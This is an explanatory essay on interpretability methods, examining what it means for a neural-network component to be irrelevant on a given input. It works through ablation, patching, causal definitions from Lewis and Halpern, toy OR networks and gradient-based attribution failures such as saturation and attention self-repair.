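# What it means for a model mechanism to be irrelevant on a given input

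## Background: what it takes to say that part of a model was not used

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often report that a capability is not involved in a behavior. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training, so nobody knows in advance which parts do what. One way to find out is to change a part and see whether the output changes. If it does not, researchers may naturally write that the model did not use that part, or that the part was irrelevant.

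That sentence doesn't specify which part of the network stands for the capability, which output the speaker has in mind, how big a change in that output would count as involvement, or what the comparison is. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, finds researchers studying single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and circuits (subgraphs proposed as the part that produces a behavior). "Component" is a neutral word for any part whose contribution someone can change separately. A mechanism is one or more components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The comparison matters because removing a component means putting some other value in its place, and the same component can seem unused with one replacement and important with another.

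Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, make a similar complaint about explanations of networks in general. They want every explanation to come with the causal questions it should answer and a measure of how wrong the answers are. They list measuring one quantity and making a claim about another among the field's failures.

### Inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In the simplest design, numbers move through a stack of layers, and each layer computes

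next layer = σ(W · previous layer + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of the result is the activation of one neuron, meaning the number that neuron holds on this pass. The weights stay the same from one input to the next and the activations do not, which is why it makes sense to ask whether the network used something on a particular input.

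Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

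### Setting values by hand

A network can be written as a structural causal model, a format that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. Such a model is a list of variables with an equation for each one. For a network, the input comes from outside the model, the activations and the output are the variables inside it, and the layers supply the equations. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network this way and notes that it has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention determine every value inside it. Interventions on weather, brains or economies are mostly thought experiments, but researchers can intervene on a network "with perfect precision and accuracy," as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023)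 point out in *Causal Abstraction*.

Let a_c(x) be the activation of component c on input x, and f(x) the output. Let f(x; c := v) be the output on x when an experimenter sets c to v and runs the rest of the network as usual. Ablating c by zeroing it gives f(x; c := 0). Patching in its value from another input x′ gives f(x; c := a_c(x′)). Setting c to the value it already has doesn't change the output, so f(x; c := a_c(x)) = f(x).

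A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a component c holds the sum of the first two. On the input [1, 3, 5], c holds 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], c holds 9. Patching that 9 into the first run changes the output to 14, so c clearly matters. If the replacement came from [2, 2, 7] instead, c would still hold 4 and the output would stay at 9. Anyone who ran only this patch would conclude that c had no part in the answer. But a single null result doesn't meet the post's standard, by which a state plays no causal role if interventions on it never affect what the network does.

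Replacement values can also mislead in the other direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives synthetic cases in which an intervention pushes a network into unrealistic internal states and activates hidden pathways, so the output changes partly because of the intervention itself. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, tries to avoid this by shifting the input until the chosen neurons become inactive, so that the network only passes through states it can reach.

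With the notation in place, the main definitions of "c is irrelevant on x" take a line each:

- Zero gradient: the slope of f(x; c := v) with respect to v is 0 at v = a_c(x), so a tiny nudge to c has no first-order effect on the output.
- No change under one ablation: f(x; c := v₀) = f(x), where v₀ is the value chosen to stand for c's absence. This is the but-for test familiar from law.
- No change under any combination of ablations: whatever other components the experimenter ablates, ablating c as well makes no further difference. (Strong irrelevance goes further and lets the other components take any values at all.)
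- Membership in no minimal sufficient set: c belongs to no set of components that reproduces f(x) with everything else ablated and that contains no smaller set able to do the same.

Some of these conditions imply others, provided the ablation values stay the same throughout. A component that makes no difference under any combination of other ablations also makes none when ablated alone, since the combinations include ablating nothing else. It also cannot belong to a minimal sufficient set, because the set would still produce the same output without it. The converses do not hold, and a zero gradient does not guarantee any of the other three conditions.

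### "What happens if" and "what would have happened"

Pearl distinguishes interventional questions from counterfactual ones. "Does this drug raise the recovery rate?" is interventional, and a trial answers it with an average over patients. "Would Anna, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?" is counterfactual. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) explains that counterfactual questions also require the background conditions to be the same in the real world and the imagined one. For Anna, those conditions include her physiology and medical history, most of it unrecorded, and nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the drug.

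For a network, the background is the input, which the researcher has. Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background from what actually happened, set the variable in question to its new value, and recompute. In a deterministic network, the first step requires no inference, and the other two compute f(x; c := v). Beckers (2025) gives the general rule in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*: once the background of a deterministic model is fixed, the probability of a counterfactual equals the probability of the same result under intervention, and it is either 0 or 1. Beckers also lists AI systems among the cases where a causal model can be complete, because people built the system it describes.

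Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more skeptical. They argue that patching performs only the middle step and lacks the structural model that the other two need, so most claims of the form "without this component the model would have answered differently" are interventional claims worded as counterfactual ones. They also ran a pilot study in which language models graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and roughly half the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods support.

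This seems too strict for a claim about a named component on a recorded input, because the structural model is the network itself and the researcher can run it. The objection has more force when the claim is about a concept. If a direction in activation space is thought to represent honesty, computing f(x; c := v) shows what that direction did on x, but not whether honesty was involved. "This capability is not involved" is usually a claim about a concept, so it needs evidence both that the component carries the capability and that the component made no difference.

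Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the predicted distribution, so a second run can differ from the first even without an intervention. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat sampling as adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest. They infer noise that fits the observed text and reuse it in the altered run. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) discusses changes to the prompt and argues that running the model again is the right general answer, and that the noise-matching method builds in a preference for outputs close to the original. The choice between these methods doesn't matter if f(x) is the vector of logits, which the model computes before any sampling. It also makes little or no difference at temperature 0, where the model always takes the top token.

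### One input or the average

Most published effects are averages over many inputs, which can hide a component's effects on individual inputs. Suppose that, compared with its ablated value, a component raises the logit of "yes" by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, but it is relevant on every input. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and would otherwise tie, the component moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73% on the first half and to 27% on the second, leaving the average at 50%.

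Averaging the absolute size of the effect fixes this case, but the average can still hide a large effect on a rare input. A component that shifts a logit by 10 on one input in a thousand and does nothing on the rest has an average absolute effect of 0.01, even though it is probably decisive on that one input. Generalizing from a single input is no safer, because a component that did nothing on one prompt may have a large effect on the next.

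The two kinds of claim also need different amounts of evidence. For a fixed input, component and replacement, one ordinary run and one altered run give the exact effect. An average has to be estimated, and by the simplest bound in Asiaee's paper, estimating the mean of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 randomly drawn tests. The result holds for the population of inputs and interventions that the tests came from. In Asiaee's example, a test swaps each internal variable with some probability, and changing that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim being tested.

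### What counts as a change

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in." The logits are 4 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 0 for Rome, which gives Paris a probability of 87%. Here is what four different ablations might do:

| Effect of the ablation | Logit of Paris | Top token | Probability of Paris | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers all three logits by 1 | 3 | Paris | 87% | same |
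| Swaps the logits of Lyon and Rome | 4 | Paris | 87% | changed |
| Lowers Paris by 1 | 3 | Paris | 71% | changed |
| Lowers Paris by 3 | 1 | Lyon | 24% | changed |

If we judge by the top token, only the component behind the last row matters. If we judge by the probability of Paris, the components behind the last two rows matter. If we use the whole distribution, the component behind the Lyon–Rome swap matters too. If we use the raw logit of Paris, that component doesn't matter, but the one behind the first row does, even though no probability has changed there.

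The same thing happens in real models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched groups of five layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. They calculated a ratio for how strongly the effect concentrates on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the difference between two logits. When they corrupted the prompt another way, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

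Probability can miss the effect of a component that pushes a token down. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that a demoted token and an average one can both end up near 0 after softmax. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) put the most trust in the logit difference when measures disagree. This is sensible when looking for components that matter, but it is not enough to show irrelevance, because the logit difference between Paris and Rome does not change when only Lyon's logit changes. Scaled scores can also hide effects. Asiaee's version of a common patching score runs from 0 (the patch recovers none of the original behavior) to 1 (it recovers all of it) and sets negative values to 0, so a patch that moves the model further from the original behavior gets the same score as one that does nothing.

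A test for irrelevance also needs a tolerance, because activations are real numbers and effects are rarely exactly zero. Bleher observes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which just reproduces the wiring diagram. Bleher therefore counts a link only when the change in the target neuron exceeds a margin scaled to that neuron. The equivalent for outputs is to call c irrelevant on x when f(x; c := v) lies within some ε of f(x). The result then depends heavily on the choice of ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 logits, and a hundred components each contribute 0.01 to the logit of Paris. Each component counts as irrelevant, but if their effects add up, ablating all hundred lowers the logit of Paris by 1, the same drop that took its probability from 87% to 71% in the table.

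## Small logical networks where two parts can each produce the output

Two components can hide each other's effects completely, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how. Let every variable be 0 (off) or 1 (on), let x be the input, and let ablation set a component to 0. Here are two networks:

- Both-on network: A = x, B = x, and Y = A OR B.
- Backup network: A = x, B = x AND NOT A, and Y = A OR B.

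On x = 1, both networks output Y = 1. In the both-on network, A and B are both on, and either alone would turn Y on. In the backup network, A turns Y on and keeps B off, but if A had been off, B would have come on and produced the same output. Philosophers call the both-on arrangement overdetermination and the backup arrangement preemption. Their usual example is two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same instant, the case is overdetermination, but if Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there, her throw preempts his.

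| Change on x = 1 | Both-on network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| None | A = 1, B = 1, Y = 1 | A = 1, B = 0, Y = 1 |
| Ablate A | A = 0, B = 1, Y = 1 | A = 0, B = 1, Y = 1 |
| Ablate B | A = 1, B = 0, Y = 1 | A = 1, B = 0, Y = 1 |
| Ablate both | A = 0, B = 0, Y = 0 | A = 0, B = 0, Y = 0 |

Y is the same in both columns on every row, and it would still be the same if we added rows that set A or B to 1. So we can't tell these networks apart using a definition based only on the output after an intervention. To distinguish them, we need to know what B was doing in the ordinary run.

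### The but-for test

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactual dependence. For events that actually happened, counterfactual dependence as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) is the same as the but-for test. Interpretability researchers still use this test to measure importance. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, scores a set of components by how far the output falls when an experimenter replaces their activations. If the output is Y and the replacement is 0, A and B each score 1 − 1 = 0 in both networks, and the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1.

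By this test, A and B are each irrelevant in both networks. In the both-on network, that leaves no relevant part to explain the output. In the backup network, the result for B seems right, since B was off, but the result for A is wrong, because A alone was keeping Y on.

Lewis tried to handle preemption by defining a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before it. This helps only if there is an event between A and Y. Suppose we add a relay neuron D that copies A, so that Y = D OR B, and A still switches B off. D depends on A. Y also depends on D, because if we set D to 0, A is still on, B stays off and Y drops to 0. The chain therefore runs from A to D to Y, and A is a cause. Now suppose that D switches B off instead of A. Setting D to 0 turns B on and Y stays at 1, so Y does not depend on D and the chain is broken.

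Philosophers call these early and late preemption. Andreas and Günther (2025) point out in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that Lewis's chains work for early preemption but not for late preemption. The chains also fail for overdetermination, where neither rock starts one. It seems odd that moving one inhibitory connection from A to its copy should decide whether A caused the output.

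### No difference under any setting

Galles and Pearl proposed a much stricter notion of irrelevance in *Axioms of Causal Relevance* (1997). In the version given by Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, changing the component must make no difference whatever values the other variables have, and this must be true on every input. For a claim about one input, we can keep x fixed and require

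f(x; c := v, W := w) = f(x; c := v′, W := w)

for all values v and v′ of c, every set W of other components, and every setting w of those components. This is strong irrelevance.

Neither A nor B meets this condition for irrelevance in either network. If we set A to 0, Y equals B, so B is relevant. A is relevant for the same reason, since Y equals A if we set B to 0. B therefore counts as relevant in the backup network even though it was off and contributed nothing to the output.

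Under this definition, irrelevant parts stay irrelevant when combined. If A and B are each strongly irrelevant, changing A and then B leaves the output the same at each step. The but-for test doesn't guarantee this. Here it counts A and B as irrelevant individually, but ablating both turns Y off. A strongly irrelevant part also stays strongly irrelevant when we fix more of the other variables, a property Bonet lists as an axiom. The but-for result for A, however, can change when we set B to 0.

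The drawback is that very few components of a real network would qualify as irrelevant. Bonet proves that a component can only be relevant if a path of connections runs from it to the output, but in a densely connected network nearly every component has such a path, and some setting of the others will usually let its effect through. Suppose Y = A OR (B AND G), where G is an internal neuron that is off on this input. G blocks B's effect here, but the definition allows us to set G to 1 and A to 0, and then B decides the output, so B counts as relevant. The definition thus comes close to just reproducing the wiring diagram, which was Bleher's complaint about single-neuron interventions.

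Ablating components in any combination is a weaker test, because each of the other components is either ablated or left to respond as usual. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. A neuron with a threshold works the same way. If A can dump only 0 or 100 kilograms, B never makes a difference, because the fish survive at 0 and die at 100 whether or not B dumps its 60. If A could dump 30, B's 60 would bring the total to 90 and kill them. B is therefore irrelevant under every combination of ablations but not strongly irrelevant.

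### Keeping the other parts as they were

Halpern's own subject is actual causation, meaning what caused what on a particular occasion. Two earlier definitions, which Halpern developed with Pearl, let other variables take values they didn't really have, within limits. The modified definition only lets us freeze other variables at their actual values. A set of variables X, with the values it actually had, is a cause of an outcome if:

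1. X really had those values and the outcome really happened.
2. We can freeze some set of other variables at their actual values (possibly none) so that changing X makes the outcome go away.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If freezing nothing is enough, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause.

In the backup network, B was actually 0. If we freeze it there and set A to 0, Y becomes 0 OR 0 = 0, so A is a cause. To test B, we have to set it to 1, and Y stays at 1 whether or not we freeze A, so B is not a cause. It isn't part of a larger cause either, because A meets the conditions without it.

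In the both-on network, B's actual value is 1, so changing A doesn't change Y, whether we hold B fixed at 1 or leave it alone. The same is true with the roles reversed. But changing both makes Y 0, so the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause." Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, each was a cause by itself. Halpern says the new definition may have an advantage because it distinguishes OR from AND, where each component is a cause by itself.

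| Definition | A, both-on | B, both-on | A, backup | B, backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Any combination of ablations | relevant | relevant | relevant | relevant |
| Strong irrelevance | relevant | relevant | relevant | relevant |
| Minimal sufficient set | member | member | member | member |
| Halpern's modified definition | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause | not a cause |

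(B is in a minimal sufficient set in the backup network only if it is free to come on when we ablate A.)

In the backup network, A produced the output while B was off, but B would have produced it if A had been off. It is therefore true that B did not matter on this input, but false that B could not have mattered. An explanation of this output can leave B out, but deleting A won't stop the output, because B will take over. The but-for test, which removes one part and lets the rest of the network respond, doesn't settle either claim about B. In this network, removing A leaves the output unchanged, even though A alone produced it.

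Halpern's test takes a lot of computation, though. Deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With twenty other components, there are already about a million sets we might try freezing.

### Missed causes in language models

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has these problems too, because most of its causal methods rely on counterfactual dependence. Redundancy is common in trained networks, though overdetermination may be rare in everyday life. Engineers can remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which increase the activation of a third neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts,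 the first two may have almost the same effect. If either is enough to activate the third, a search that removes one component at a time could miss both.

How often this happens is less clear. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects often add up, so removing one still causes a measurable drop. Backup attention heads, which take over when researchers ablate other heads, provided better evidence for preemption. Mueller thinks simple ablations would find the active component here and miss only the backup. This is right if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but in the backup network, B makes up for all of it, so ablating A alone reveals neither component.

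Mueller's other argument is that dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker lives. We can write this as

duck = boulder, hit = boulder AND NOT duck.

With the boulder at 1, the hiker ducks and is not hit. If we set duck to 0, the boulder hits the hiker, so survival depends on ducking. Ducking depends on the boulder, but if we set the boulder to 0, the hiker survives anyway, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, an early component in a neural network could switch on a later one that the output depends on, yet have no overall effect on the output.

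Dependence carries over from the first variable to the last if the middle variable lies on every path between them and the first can bring about every value of the middle one. The boulder example fails the first condition because the boulder also threatens the hiker by a path that bypasses the duck. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads will often meet these conditions. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer might, but it is usually too coarse to interpret.

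Mueller used Pythia 70M, a small language model from 2023 with about 70 million parameters, to show what a search can leave out. Marks and colleagues (2024) had studied how this model predicts "4" after a numbered list from 1 to 3. They used features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network identifies and that are easier to interpret than neurons. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that fed into it.

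Mueller reran the same method, but measured effects on the layer 3 feature rather than on the model's output. This time a chain appeared in which layer 0 features detected particular numbers, layer 1 features detected sequences of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features detected increasing sequences. A second chain started with features for all commas and narrowed to commas in lists of numbers. So the original search had left out components that help explain where the succession feature comes from.

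This evidence comes from one feature in one small model, and Mueller labeled the upstream features by hand. Those features may have affected the output, but too weakly for the original search to keep them. The evidence supports the claim that a circuit can be an incomplete explanation more strongly than the claim that non-transitivity made it incomplete.

Mueller argues that missing a few components matters even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the gaps would not be random. The rock and boulder cases are all-or-nothing, but the same problem can arise in neural networks, where effects come in degrees. A strong effect of one neuron on a second, and of the second on the output, doesn't guarantee a strong effect of the first on the output. Researchers also usually apply a cutoff at the end, which turns the degrees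 back into a yes or no.

### Proposed remedies

The obvious remedy is to ablate components together, but there are too many combinations to try them all, so Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set step by step. Mueller also recommends using more varied prompts and keeping some components that affect other components without directly affecting the output. To see which methods find overdetermination and preemption, Mueller recommends building toy models known to contain them.

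Another suggestion is to use both noising, which puts values from a corrupted input into a clean run, and denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising can recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse.

Noising and denoising can identify different parts of the same network. Suppose A and B both copy the input x, and Y = A OR B. Let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. If we noise A by setting it to 0 on the clean input, Y stays at 1 because B is still on. The same holds for B, so noising finds neither. If we denoise A by starting with everything at 0 and setting A to 1, Y turns on. The same holds for B, so denoising finds both. If Y were A AND B, noising either part would turn Y off, but restoring only one would leave Y at 0, so noising would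 find both and denoising would find neither.

Denoising also gives a sensible result in the backup network. Restoring A's clean value turns Y on, and restoring B's clean value, which is 0, does nothing. This agrees with Halpern's definition, under which A is a cause and B isn't. Mueller's test for inactive components is slightly different: inject a high activation and see whether the behavior appears. Setting B to 1 in the corrupted run turns Y on, so injection finds the backup. But this is evidence of what B can do, and it would be a mistake to report it as evidence of what B did on the clean input.

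It also helps to patch everything except the proposed explanation. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post, tries this on a toy network. Several subcircuits had perfect sufficiency scores, and several had perfect necessity scores. Only the tests that patched the rest of the network singled out one subcircuit, and even those could not distinguish between versions of it with different connections. In the both-on network, suppose A is proposed as the full explanation. Restoring A in a corrupted run turns Y on, but so does restoring everything except A, so something else must also be able to produce the output.

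*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that redundant circuits can make patching misleading. It recommends checking that patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. This is a good standard for showing that a whole circuit produces a behavior, but it's too demanding as a test of whether a single part contributed. When A and B are both on, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so neither would pass.

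### Two variables that are always equal

In the both-on network, A and B have the same value on every input. If we could only choose inputs and watch the output, we would have no way of knowing which of them Y uses. Here are four possible wirings:

| Wiring | Y on x = 0 | Y on x = 1 | Y on x = 1 with A ablated | Y on x = 1 with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
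| Y = A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A AND B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two ablations together identify how Y depends on A and B, but one alone isn't enough. If ablating A leaves Y at 1, Y may not depend on A at all, or B may produce the output when A is removed.

Interventions can fail to show which of two variables causes the output if they never give the variables different values. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, another forum post, considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. The post examines whether a simpler causal model is a valid abstraction of this one, meaning that interventions on the simpler model match interventions on the original. Its standard only requires this match for interventions on intermediate variables, so a simpler model that treats the unused input as the cause can pass,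 even though it predicts the wrong output when the two inputs differ.

A commenter suggested specifying that the simpler model applies only when the inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the model a good explanation. The author seems right when the claim is about what a network used. If two properties always occur together in the test prompts, a researcher can predict the output from either one, but that is no reason to say that the network uses both.

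### What philosophers still dispute

Philosophers disagree about whether each overdetermining event is a cause. Lewis wrote in 1986 that "Both or neither must count as causes," and was willing to let the best overall theory decide. Others, including L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, think it is common sense that both are. For reports about neural networks, Halpern's "part of a cause" seems the most useful answer, because it comes with the set one would have to change to remove the output.

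It is harder to decide which facts we may hold fixed. Under Halpern's definition, A is a cause in the backup network because we may keep B off while A is off, a combination the network would never produce by itself. Andreas and Günther ask why this should be allowed when the same move gives a silly answer for the hiker. If the boulder had never come loose, but we hold fixed that it was rolling, the hiker would not have ducked and would have died. By that reasoning, the boulder's coming loose caused the hiker to survive.

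Switches raise the same difficulty. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join up again further on, so the train arrives either way, and most people would say that flipping the switch didn't cause the arrival. In a model with a single variable for which track the train took, Halpern's definition agrees. But suppose we use a separate variable for each track:

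right = flip, left = NOT flip, arrival = right OR left.

On x = 1, these equations are the same as those of the backup network with a relay added. If we hold the left track empty and undo the flip, the train never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause.

Halpern answers that we should disregard a world where the switch points left and the train still isn't on the left track, because it is less normal than the actual one. But this argument would also rule out A as a cause in the backup network, since calling A a cause there relies on the same kind of abnormal world, one where B stays off when A is off. For a neural network, we can at least run another test by setting A to 1 on x = 0. Y comes on if A produces the output itself, as in the backup network, but stays off if A only chooses which path a signal takes, because there is no signal to send.

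A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The victim survives if there is an antidote OR no poison, and both are true, so the equations match those of the both-on network. Yet people who call both rocks causes will usually deny that the antidote saved anyone. Some philosophers conclude that a causal model also needs to specify which values are normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blanchard and Schaffer reply that the models in such cases leave out important variables, and that nobody has a clear enough notion of normality for this purpose. The normal value of a neuron is even less clear, and choosing one is much like choosing the value that represents the neuron's absence in an ablation.

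Some philosophers want to stop testing for causation by removing the cause. Andreas and Günther (2022) start from a model that leaves open whether the effect happens, and ask whether adding the cause brings it about. This is a bit like denoising, and it handles overdetermination because each rock is enough to break the bottle. But these theories are also controversial. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, argues that one of the pair's supposedly factual theories is partly counterfactual, and Beckers calls an earlier definition of theirs "damaged beyond repair." Mueller would keep the counterfactual approach for neural networks, because researchers can run whatever interventions they like, and thinks the difficulty is running enough of them in a large model.

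## A saturated unit whose gradient is zero

The variables in the last section were either on or off. Activations in a real network vary continuously, so we can measure how fast the output changes when we nudge a component slightly. This rate is the gradient. A single backward pass (a sweep through the network from output to input) computes it for every component at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. Researchers who study large models therefore often start with gradients, and they can easily conclude from a zero gradient that a component did nothing.

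Take the function

f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to show what goes wrong with plain gradients. At a = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, but setting a to 0 moves the output from 1 to 0. The unit is saturated: it has already pushed the output as far as it will go, so small changes to it have no effect.

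Conversely, a unit can have a nonzero gradient even though removing it doesn't change the output. Let f(a) = a(1 − a), with a = 1. The slope is 1 − 2a = −1, so the output is sensitive to small changes in a. But the output is 0 at both a = 1 and a = 0, so removing the unit by setting a to 0 has no effect. Halving a changes the output to f(0.5) = 0.25.

A zero gradient is neither sufficient nor necessary for an ablation to have no effect, because the gradient measures how the output changes near the unit's current activation, while an ablation compares the outputs at two activations that may be far apart.

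### Three scores built from gradients

Let g_c(x) be the gradient for component c on input x, where c's activation is a_c(x). The simplest score is gradient times activation:

a_c(x) · g_c(x).

It estimates how much the output would drop if we set c to zero. Attribution patching does the same for a patch from another input x′:

(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · g_c(x) ≈ f(x; c := a_c(x′)) − f(x).

Both scores extrapolate in a straight line from the slope at the current value. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component on a pair of prompts. This can save an enormous amount of computation compared with patching each component separately. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

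Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a path instead of taking it at one end. For a function F of several variables, an input x and a baseline x′ that stands for absence, variable i gets

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated gradients moves all the variables together along a straight line from baseline to input. The method was originally applied to input features such as pixels, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends it to neurons inside the network.

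With only one variable, adding up the slope along the path gives the total change in output, so the score equals the effect of ablation. With a baseline of 0, the score is correctly 1 for the saturated unit and 0 for a(1 − a). With two variables, the score can differ from the effect of ablation. One example is min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, a continuous version of the both-on network. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum a + b reaches 1 halfway. The slope with respect to a is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so a gets a score of 0.5, and so does b by the same calculation. Yet removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each has an ablation effect of 0.

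| Function, point and variable | Slope | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Drop when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a) at a = 2, for a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a(1 − a) at a = 1, for a | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, for a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(a, b) at a = 1, b = 3, for b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to show irrelevance. Along the path b is always three times a, so a sets the minimum throughout and gets all the credit. But setting b to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and note that another method, based on Shapley values (discussed again in the section on circuits checked by proof), would give each variable half the credit. They consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. That may be true for sharing out credit, but b's score of 0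 is wrong as a prediction of how much the output changes when b is set to 0.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with axioms, meaning conditions that any reasonable score should meet. Three of them bear on irrelevance:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable's score is not zero.
- Dummy: if the function does not depend on a variable at all, its score is zero.
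- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, as the saturated unit shows. Integrated gradients satisfy all three axioms, but none of the three guarantees that a variable with a score of zero is irrelevant. The dummy axiom guarantees only the converse, that a variable scores zero if it makes no difference on any input. The sensitivity axiom rules out some false zeros, but only where the baseline differs from the input in a single variable. In the min(a, b) example they differ in both variables, so the axiom doesn't apply.

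Together the two variables change the output by 1, so completeness requires their scores to add up to 1. The variables are interchangeable, so each gets 0.5, as the third row shows. This 0.5 is a share of a joint effect, rather like a numerical version of Halpern's "part of a cause", and shouldn't be read as the effect of removing a.

### False zeros in attention

Softmax, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1, saturates easily. With two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. At d = 10, the weight is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.000045. Suppose a patch changes d to −10. The weight falls almost to 0, but the straight-line estimate of the change is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009, which is too small by a factor of roughly a thousand.

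Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia 12B, especially among queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after each query or key patch and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Softmax also produces a different kind of zero. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we ablate the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores changes it. They derive the slope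 of the output z with respect to score j as

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ s_k (g_j − g_k),

where the sum runs over the other positions k, s_k is the weight on position k, and g_k is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. When the positions with substantial weight all contribute the same thing, every difference g_j − g_k that matters is zero, and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it on every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

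I would not count this zero as an approximation error, at least for a single ablation.

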